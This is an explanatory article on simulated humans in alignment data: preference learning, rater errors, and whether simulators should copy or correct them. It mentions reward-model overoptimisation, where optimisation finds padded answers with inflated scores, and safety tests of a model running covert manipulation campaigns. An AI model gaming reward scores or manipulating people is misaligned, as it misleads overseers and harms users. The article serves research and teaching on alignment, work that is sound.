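# When Simulated Humans Should Reproduce Human Errors in Alignment Data

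## How language models stand in for people in alignment work

In AI research, simulated humans are language models that stand in for people whose judgements, opinions or behaviour a developer would otherwise collect. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. With a suitable prompt, it can fill in a survey, compare two answers or write one side of a chat much as a person would. Developers use simulated humans in alignment work, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because human participants are expensive and slow to recruit.

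People contradict themselves and miss factual errors in fluent prose. Anyone who builds a stand-in for them therefore has to choose between a faithful simulator, which behaves as people do, mistakes included, and a corrected simulator, which gives the judgement people would give without a specified error. The choice has its most direct effect when the stand-in's output becomes training data.

### How preference data trains a model

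A developer gives a prompt to a model that can already follow instructions and samples two outputs. A rater reads both and picks the better one. After many thousands of prompts, the developer has preference data, which is a list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected output. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to assign numerical scores that tend to be higher for chosen outputs than for rejected ones.

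In the last stage the developer optimises the original model against those scores, usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. Raters take no part in this stage, so the reward model scores outputs that nobody has compared, and whatever it has learnt from the raters' mistakes affects all of those scores.

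Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how choices come about. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. With a rationality parameter, β (beta), it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs, and β measures how reliably choices follow the difference between them. Suppose r_A = 2 and r_B = 1. A rater then picks A about 73% of the time if β = 1 and about 95% of the time if β = 3. If β = 0, the rater picks at random.

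In training, the developer knows the choices and searches for the rewards that make them most probable. If 73% of raters pick A, then β = 1 implies a reward gap of 1, and β = 0.5 implies a gap of 2. The developer cannot tell which is correct using the comparisons alone, because the formula uses only the product of β and the gap. Developers commonly fix β at 1, so any difference in the true β changes the size of the fitted rewards instead.

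The parameter describes random error, which makes judgements inconsistent but doesn't push them in any consistent direction. It cannot represent systematic bias, which repeatedly pushes judgements the same way. If raters regularly overrate confident wording, the fitted rewards will be higher for confident wording.

A reward model is also an approximation, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so some outputs score better than they deserve. Light optimisation mostly finds outputs that really are better, but heavier optimisation finds more and more outputs with inflated scores. Overoptimisation is the point past which a higher reward-model score goes with worse true quality. In best-of-n sampling with n = 4, the winner is usually a decent answer. With n = 10,000, the pool may well contain a few outputs that the reward model badly overrates, such as a page of confident padding, and the method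 favours these because it picks the highest score.

### Four jobs for a simulated person

Language models replace people most directly in labelling, where a model called a simulated rater gives the preference judgements a human annotator would otherwise give. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a simulated rater built from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each prompt and pair of responses, the rater computes two rewards, converts them into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula (β fixed at 1), and draws the choice at random with that probability. Given rewards of 2 and 1, it would pick the lower-scoring response 27% of the time. The rater is deliberately much larger than the models being trained, because human choices may be too complex for a small model to capture fully, and the simulated choices were meant to pose the same difficulty.

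A simulated respondent answers a survey or an experiment in place of a person. A developer who wants to know how people would like an assistant to handle political questions could try the questionnaire on simulated respondents before paying for a human panel. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of simulated research subjects, describes a 2024 project in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people from a US-representative sample and put each transcript into a model's prompt. The simulated versions predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. This comparison uses a self-consistency baseline, which measures how well a person's judgement predicts the same person's repeated judgement. Perfect prediction would be an unreasonable target because people do not reproduce their own answers perfectly.

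A simulated user writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI system. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o both in this role and as a rater, alongside a human experiment. The researchers gave GPT-4o each human participant's profile, including demographics and a self-description of values. In one condition, GPT-4o read the four transcripts from a person's trial and ranked them. In the other, it received the same instruction as the person, such as to discuss something controversial, then held its own conversations with all four models and ranked those. The researchers call the ranking-only condition easier and note that it "peeks" at the real conversations. A stand-in that also writes the user's turns can make errors in what it asks as well as in how it rates the replies.

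Some developers give these roles to different models. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against simulated users, with one model writing the user's turns and two LLM judges scoring the finished conversation. An LLM judge is a language model asked to score or compare outputs, whether or not it is meant to imitate people.

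Safety testers need users who are malicious or in distress, and recruiting such people would be difficult or wrong. For the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, policy experts at the company specified a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model wrote the user's messages. One set of tests, on covert influence campaigns, has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. The simulated user often asks for ordinary-looking help, such as debugging code or editing copy, and gradually reveals the deceptive purpose.

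A model can also act as the judge in such tests. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that converses with a target model through simulated users and simulated software tools, then scores the target's behaviour.

### From human raters to AI feedback

Preference data first came from human raters, and the cost of their time limited how much a developer could gather. In December 2022 Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, in which a model does part of the labelling using a written list of principles, the constitution. In the first phase, the model criticises and revises its own outputs according to the principles. TDWI (2026), an education company for the data industry, explains that in the second phase the model generates pairs of responses, and a separate model decides which response in each pair better follows the constitution. Those decisions serve as the preference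 data for training a reward model, and the rest of the pipeline is unchanged.

Other researchers soon used AI labels without a constitution. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted commercial models to choose as crowdworkers would, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

Large developers now combine human and AI feedback. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude and explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Eight months later Anthropic was still using crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) also lists human trainers among the company's sources of training data.

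Developers now routinely use simulated people to test models. Anthropic has included Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a behavioural audit that covers thousands of simulated scenarios. OpenAI tests for problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm by having simulated users hold long conversations that develop in response to the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with simulated attackers that adjust their strategy from turn to turn.

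Both companies have found limits to using simulated people. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a manipulation campaign, and the model scored in the range that the company associates with one of its risk thresholds. But Anthropic considered the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations, then said it would investigate "disparities" between those evaluations and its online testing.

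### Imitating people and judging well

The evaluator in Constitutional AI and the simulated annotators of Dubois and colleagues both produce preference labels, but they have different targets. The simulated annotators should match the choices people would have made, while the evaluator, acting as a judge, should match a reference label, meaning a judgement drawn from verified facts, experts or careful deliberation. The two targets are easy to confuse because they coincide where ordinary raters are right, the labels look identical, and one model can produce either kind after a change of prompt.

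An LLM judge that follows written principles is meant to apply them, not to imitate people. If Claude ranks two responses by the constitution and most crowd workers rank them the other way, the disagreement alone does not count against Claude's ranking, since the workers may have misread the responses or hold different values. A simulated rater is meant to reproduce the workers' rankings, so the same disagreement would by definition be a failure.

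OpenAI uses both standards in one system card. It has GPT-4o rate pairs of responses for harmful stereotypes to measure whether GPT-5.5 Instant treats users with typically male and typically female names differently. It supports those ratings by citing their consistency with human ratings. To count factual errors, it uses a grading model with web access. Agreement with casual readers would be weak evidence that this second grader is accurate, because casual readers miss many of the errors it is meant to find.

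Progress towards one aim can set back the other. Anthis and colleagues give the example of English people who hold an inaccurate view of the French, which an accurate simulation of their opinions has to reproduce. But developers train assistants to be truthful and inoffensive, and Anthis and colleagues argue that a "harmless" model may simulate people worse because it censors their real biases. The random draw in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* raises the same conflict on a smaller scale. Choosing the lower-scoring response 27% of the time makes sense when simulating an inconsistent rater, but not when judging which response is better.

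### A longer answer that is wrong

Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether an eight-month-old can have honey. Answer A is four tidy paragraphs long and concludes that small amounts are fine. Answer B correctly says, in two sentences, to wait until the first birthday because honey can carry the bacteria that cause infant botulism. Of 100 raters, 65 prefer A because it looks more thorough and few raters know about botulism.

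A faithful simulator would choose A in about 65% of comparisons. With β = 1, a reward model that fitted those choices exactly would score A about 0.62 higher than B. If we assumed the raters were careless and set β to 0.5, the gap would double to 1.24. No positive value of β would give B the higher score, because the formula always gives it to the answer chosen more often, however unreliable the raters. An assistant optimised against these scores would learn to write more answers like A.

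A corrected simulator would choose B. Whoever builds it has to know that A is wrong and decide what the raters' error was. Missing the botulism risk is clearly an error, but liking a fuller explanation may be a real preference, and a simulator that penalised all long answers would erase it.

Developers already make this kind of correction to automated scores. OpenAI found that HealthBench, its benchmark for health conversations, can reward longer responses because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. The company now deducts 2.99 points (on a scale of 100) for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and responses under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. GPT-5.1 Instant led GPT-5.3 Instant by 50.8 to 47.9 before the adjustment, and both score 49.6 after it. Because the adjustment only accounts for length, it would narrow A's advantage over B without penalizing A for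 being dangerous.

Whether the stand-in should also prefer A depends on its use. If its labels will train the assistant, copying the raters teaches the assistant to give parents bad advice. If a survey is meant to forecast which answer the public would pick, 65% for A is the correct result, and a corrected simulator would get the forecast wrong. A safety test may need both behaviours. The simulated parent should believe the long answer, as many real parents would, because a parent who spots the mistake at once would hide the harm the test is meant to find. The judge reading the transcript, however, has to know about the botulism.

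## Which departures count as human error

The builder of a corrected simulator first needs a standard for deciding which judgements are errors. The raters who liked the long answer about honey were wrong about a medical fact. Other judgements contradict what the rater would say after more thought, or what the same rater said an hour earlier. Some judgements surprise a developer without violating any standard.

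| Departure | What happens | Standard that makes it an error | Who can set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary in no consistent direction | Consistency | The rater, by answering again |
| Systematic bias | Something irrelevant keeps pushing judgements the same way | A fact, or the rater's considered view | Whoever can establish the fact; otherwise the rater |
| Missing knowledge | The rater reasons from incomplete or false information | A fact | People with evidence or expertise |
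| Opinion made up on the spot | The rater has no settled view and assembles one from whatever the question brings to mind | Consistency across occasions and wordings | The rater; nobody else can supply the missing view |
| Disagreement about values | Raters want different things | None | Nobody, though the developer must still choose a policy |
| Simulator artefact | The simulator makes an error that the people it imitates do not | Records of how those people behave | The people imitated, through their data |

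With enough labels, random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic bias remains. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. When an annotator gives two contradictory answers, at least one of them does not express a stable view, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Consistency is also a weak standard, because an annotator can be consistently wrong.

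*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater without medical expertise who twice marks a true claim as false, namely that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. The paper models a label as the true answer plus three sources of error: the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary noise such as tiredness. For subjective tasks it adds a term for how that particular rater interprets the item. The stable tendencies include both lack of expertise and ideological slant, so measuring them doesn't tell a developer whether a rater is uninformed or biased. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) likewise lists both irrationality and incomplete or inaccurate information as influences on human decisions. The simplest way to tell whether a rater is uninformed or biased is to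 give them the missing fact and ask again.

New facts often won't resolve a disagreement about values. Xu and Jurgens report that raters' moral values influence their judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI are, the ratings depended on both the request and the rater's perspective. A developer has to decide what the assistant will do when raters disagree in this way, but that decision doesn't make the raters who disagree with it mistaken.

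Simulator artefacts are easy to confuse with human errors. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine language models on survey questions and found that their response biases generally did not match people's. How well a model reproduced the spread of human opinion did not predict whether it reproduced these biases. Newer models have since replaced those nine, but artefacts are still hard to recognise. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time and a simulated rater does so 80% of the time, the simulator's bias looks human, but the extra 20 percentage points are an artefact. A developer can find this artefact only by comparing the simulator with data from people.

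### Opinions made up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that were close to random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) applies this finding to the human preference data used to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It distinguishes non-attitudes, which are answers that people with no view give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, from constructed preferences, which people form while answering. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that many preferences are constructed, which would explain why people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" and when it has a "10% mortality rate". People will even choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

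*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold to their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained each decision. On a fifth of the trials, the page asking for the explanation showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

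Wu takes this as evidence that raters construct their preferences during the task. It is better evidence about memory and self-explanation than about the original choice. A person may prefer one text for good reasons and forget which it was a minute later, and the page never showed the two responses side by side. Some participants who reported no swap also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they still remembered something about it.

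A non-attitude can't be corrected in a simulator, because removing the inconsistency leaves no judgement to give. A simulated rater could instead report that it has no preference, an option many preference tasks don't offer people.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's conversations with language models and their scores for the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests for harmfulness. Both use a 100-point scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if one rater's scores for them differed by 15 points or more. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

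Both figures include pairs in which a careful rater could give the two items different scores. Only 65 of the 136 gaps in PRISM concerned an identical prompt and reply, and four of the seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts differed in how harmful they were. A stricter count uses only the 281 PluriHarms comparisons in which the two requests meant the same thing. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these.

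The PRISM data also contain 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four more cases looked like confusion about the task, and the last looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The 44 contradictions are clear in the data, but the split between categories depends on the coding rules. The coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so an inconsistent score for a greeting will almost always be classified as a non-attitude.

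In PluriHarms, one rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and zero to a reworded version of the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, but it could just as well be missing knowledge, if the rater didn't know what boron does in a reactor and so couldn't tell that the two requests meant the same thing.

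According to their abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then divided each rater's variance within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores. They split the raters at the median and simulated panels of five, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

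The 18.6% is hard to reconcile with those counts. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so if the simulation used all of them, 17 changes would be about 11%. Adding the 11 changes from the opposite filter gives 28, or 18.7%, but that total does not measure the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, from which Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive and that inconsistency is not just symmetric noise. But their measure counts varied scores within a theme as inconsistency. A rater who scores mild and severe privacy requests differently can look less consistent than one who gives every privacy request a 90, although the first rater is paying closer attention. The filter may therefore remove careful raters along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering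 would improve a reward model. The data are also narrow, since the PluriHarms raters were all in the US and scored requests in English without seeing AI replies.

### One set of labels, two standards

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used the raters' own considered views as the standard for error. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether the first made the second true, made it false or did neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and marked which ones made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their explanation. The annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations, but 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one error.

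Peers did not always agree with an annotator's second thoughts. In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later withdrew the label, correctly, because a low minimum price does not rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the withdrawn explanation, so a developer who relied on a majority of peers would have kept the mistake.

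Chew and colleagues analysed the same labels twice, first counting any departure from the consensus as an error and then counting only labels that the annotator later rejected. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on other items by the first standard, but about a third lower by the second. The main source of variation also changed, from the items to the individual annotators. Part of the first result is circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from patterns in the annotations. Even so, a developer who trained a simulator to avoid errors on these data would remove quite different judgements depending on which standard they used.

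### Who may set the standard

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), philosopher Steve Coyne argues that what counts as an error depends on why the developer asked people. He describes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, as in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Designers can then overrule a rater whenever they disagree. Raters may instead provide evidence about facts, where expertise counts, or about what a community thinks. Someone who reports the community's view accurately has made no error, even if the community is wrong. Or raters may have authority, as a representative sample of the public that settles a question much as a legislature does. Their decision then gives the developer a reason to act on it, even if the developer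 would have decided otherwise.

A simulated rater has the same role as the human raters had. If a developer wants evidence about facts, it makes sense to give the simulated rater knowledge the humans lacked. If the developer has promised the public a say, replacing the public's answer with a better-informed one breaks that promise, unless the public agreed to the replacement.

The developer also influences the answers by choosing the raters and writing their instructions. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes preference collection as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, because it gathers opinions and also determines what a system may output. It argues that, as survey research, current practice falls short of established standards on basics such as which population the raters represent and whether the questions measure what they are supposed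 to. Developers tell raters in advance what "good" behaviour is, and filter out or merge many of their disagreements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changes to the interface and to raters' training altered raters' expressed preferences even when the underlying reward stayed the same.

Some apparent rater errors are faults in the question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and still disagree on every pair of responses, so repeating the question won't expose the problem. A simulator that copies their answers reproduces the effects of the bad wording, and one that "corrects" either rater leaves the wording unfixed.

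### Hard cases

The Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, is the standard example of a bias that breaks a rule of logic. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the chance that she is a bank teller is 5%, and 80% of bank tellers like her are feminists, then the chance of both is 4%. Someone who still prefers the second option after reading this argument is wrong, even if that is their considered view. However, some people may hear the first option as "a bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case they have misunderstood the question and their sense of probability may be fine.

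Raters' liking for long answers is harder to classify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes biases as leading to decisions that people would not endorse on deeper reflection. It says that raters may have a "preference or bias" for longer responses, and that tired or unmotivated raters may use length as a sign of quality. By DeepMind's test, only using length this way is clearly an error, since a rested and motivated rater would presumably not endorse it.

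Approving of flattery is likewise an error in some cases and not in others. If an assistant calls a weak essay excellent, any competent teacher would say the praise is wrong, and a student who rates the reply highly because they believe the praise lacks knowledge. A student who suspects the truth but rates the reply highly because they enjoy the praise may regret that choice on reflection, or may say they only wanted encouragement. The choice is an error by the student's own standard only if they would regret it.

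A rater who prefers a blunt tone has made no error, unless they took bluntness as proof that the answer was correct. A rater whose religion forbids alcohol also makes no error by marking down a recipe that uses wine. If the same rater said that the wine made the dish poisonous, that claim would be false and could be corrected, but the objection to alcohol would remain. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the importance of religion to a rater did not predict inconsistency, so there is no sign that religious raters are less reliable.

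Suppose an assistant tells a frightened user to stop taking a medicine if a rash appears, and the user reads this as an instruction to stop at once. This is clearly an error given the words on the screen, and the user would recognize it as one once calm. But if many frightened people misread the same sentence, the assistant should have written it differently, so a simulated user should misread it too, like the simulated parent who believes the answer about honey.

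Choices alone cannot settle the cases that turn on preference. Suppose A is 400 words longer than B, and B is better by one point of quality. The first rater sees that B is better but values each extra hundred words at half a point. The second cares only about quality but overestimates it by half a point for every hundred words. For both of them, A comes out ahead by 2 − 1 = 1 point, so with β = 1 both choose A about 73% of the time. Their choices will match on every other pair as well, because both follow the same formula:

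P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (quality gap + 0.5 × length gap)))

A corrected simulator should keep the first rater's choices and change the second's, but the developer can't tell which rater is which from comparisons alone, however many there are. The developer needs other evidence, and could get it by asking each rater to score quality separately, or by showing them a shorter version of A and asking what they miss.

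### Outputs with a knowable quality

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the whole subject as a problem of "systematic human error". Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists causes including limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. AISI asks how to train a model well when it knows more about the task than the people judging it. Its proposals include weighting judgements by the raters' confidence, letting raters discuss before they decide, and giving them AI assistants. AISI states that it assumes the outputs have some quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at first.

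The assumption suits AISI's main example, code that human judges cannot evaluate by reading it, because someone can run the code. It also suits the honey question and the Linda problem. It fails for the blunt tone and the wine, where there is no hidden quality for a better-informed rater to discover. "Moral blind spots" fall in between. Almost everyone now would say that defenders of slavery had one, but saying it of a rater who objects to fertility treatment means taking a side on a question people still dispute.

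It can also fail because an output has several qualities that conflict. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%, slightly worse than chance. GPT-4 produced the original labels, so these are not human errors. But human raters face the same trade-off, and a rater who gives safety more weight than it has in the dataset is not mistaken for that reason.

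Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues doubt that the target is fixed. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, they write that human values depend on context, differ between cultures and change over time, and they list what human feedback measures as an open question. Two of the five work at AISI. Their doubts don't undermine AISI's approach to code or medicine, but they do mean that a developer should decide whether each kind of judgement has a right answer before calling the raters wrong.

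### The charge of paternalism

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people hold "true preferences" which cognitive bias can obscure, and tries to recover what a person would choose without the bias. A language model estimates how likely each human choice is to reflect a bias, and training gives less weight to choices that are more likely to be biased. Critics of such methods can fairly ask who decides which preferences are true. Raters never learn that their answers counted for less, so they cannot object. If Slovic is right that people often have no already formed preference to uncover, the "true" one may be what the developer would have preferred.

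The reply is that paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and raters aren't choosing for themselves. Discounting a rater's vote for the honey answer takes nothing away from the rater and may protect a stranger's child. The rater would probably approve, too, since they were trying to pick the answer that helps parents. Horter and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes want a machine to follow what they mean rather than their literal words.

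This reply is convincing for factual mistakes and for choices that raters themselves take back, but much weaker for tastes and values. If users like long answers and a developer trains that preference away because short ones are supposedly better for them, the developer is being paternalistic in the ordinary sense. Coyne also warns that a developer that claims to follow the judgement of experts or the public while keeping control of the outcome can appear to hand over responsibility for the results when it has kept most of it.

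The safest way to decide whether a label is an error is to ask the rater who gave it, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did when they let annotators withdraw their own labels. This is slow, since each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling the 500 items and another 15 reviewing them. The annotators also reviewed their labels after seeing everyone else's reasons, which may have swayed them as well as informed them.

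## Why predicting people does not reveal what they want

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a simulator able to predict every choice a person would make would not necessarily reveal that person's values. His argument applies to developers who might hope to learn what raters want from a simulator because asking raters to review their own labels is slow.

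### Christiano's argument

Christiano considers a plan in which an AI system watches what a user says and does, infers what the user wants, and helps bring it about. Researchers call this inference inverse reinforcement learning when the wants take the form of a reward function. To isolate the difficulty, he assumes the developer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The developer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" problem because real developers have far less to work with, but he considers it wide open.

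His reasoning has four steps:

1. Many important uses of AI require better decisions than the best available human would make, so the system has to depart from human behaviour somewhere.
2. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the mistakes along with everything else. A system that acts on it reaches human performance and stops there.
3. To do better, the system needs an error model, which specifies the behaviour to discard. Whatever it keeps then counts as the expression of the person's values.
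4. Ordinary machine learning cannot find the error model, because it selects models for accuracy, and accuracy gives no guidance on which parts of the behaviour were good.

The table also contains what the person would say if asked whether a choice was a mistake, even after a year of thought. But these answers are themselves behaviour, so the developer still has to decide which to believe.

Most error models in use are simple, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes people follow their values with some randomness. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution. In a principled account, the brain would most likely be optimising something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants from an assistant. He expects that describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as fully modelling their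 behaviour.

He concedes that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally. They may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose raters compare short answers with long ones, and β = 1. In World 1, the short answer is better by 0.5, but raters' bias toward length adds 1 to their rating of the long answer. In World 2, the long answer is better by 0.5 and raters have no bias.

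| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True lead of the short answer | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bonus that raters give to length | 1 | 0 |
| Lead as raters see it | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Raters who pick the short answer | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Better answer | Short | Long |

Collecting a million more labels would measure the 37.8% more precisely but would not show which world the developer is in. A simulated rater that picks the short answer 37.8% of the time imitates the raters perfectly in both. A reward model that fits the labels will put the long answer ahead by 0.5, which is right only in World 2. If the developer subtracts a length bonus of 1, the short answer leads by 0.5, which is right only in World 1. In this example, correcting an error that raters don't make is therefore as harmful as copying an error that they do make.

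The developer could run an experiment by padding one answer with filler. World 1 raters would choose the padded version 73% of the time, and World 2 raters 50%. This separates the two worlds, but only because the developer has assumed that filler is worthless. Raters who really valued the extra length at 1 would also choose the padded version 73% of the time, and they would be right to prefer it.

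The same 37.8% could come from a group in which 37.8% of raters always prefer short answers and the rest always prefer long ones, with no error or randomness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in such a group, and that developers need rankings of three or more responses to do so. But rankings would not distinguish World 1 from World 2, because raters would give long answers the same bonus when ranking them.

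### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour that the observer saw.

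Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations like this because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function (Kolmogorov complexity). Three absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In the second, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment and never makes a mistake. In the third, the person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

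Any explanation of a person's behaviour has to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The absurd explanations are nearly that short, because each consists of that program and a few extra lines.

A model of a person predicts the same behaviour if we reverse the sign of the person's true reward function and use a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. This adds only two minus signs to the code, so we cannot tell a person's values from their exact opposite by choosing the simpler model.

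Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their reasons are qualitative. For example, a true account would have to specify why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The formal results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one where the true explanation is a single character. But even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed values remain about as simple as the true ones.

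In the two-worlds example, World 2 is the simpler account because it needs no length bonus. But it would be simpler even if the raters lived in World 1, and a developer who always chose the simpler account would treat every systematic error as a value.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the 2017 paper, Armstrong compares the problem to choosing between physical theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an assistant will behave differently depending on which one it acts on. It would write short answers in World 1 and long ones in World 2.

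To infer what people want from their behavior, developers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or rationality that they can't get from observation alone. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. A developer might assume that people pursue their goals almost rationally, or that a person has the same biases in similar tasks.

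Another option is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Bob has been betting confidently, but Alice calls with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She may want his money and have gone by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he would. Either goal would explain her call, though in this hand they are exact opposites. If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and not Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This works only if we know what the parts of her reasoning stand for, which is much harder to determine in a brain than in a computer program with labelled variables. Examining a simulated rater is no substitute for examining the person, because the simulator may reach the same choice in a different way.

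### Good predictions with the wrong values

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the biases from data. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some had no bias. Each type came with and without random noise, making twelve variants in all. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measured how much of the maximum true reward those plans obtained.

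The results for the simulated person who made no mistakes show how far prediction and values can come apart:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Learn both, starting from a planner trained on optimal behaviour | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner on tasks with known rewards, then infer the other rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
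| Assume an exact, optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

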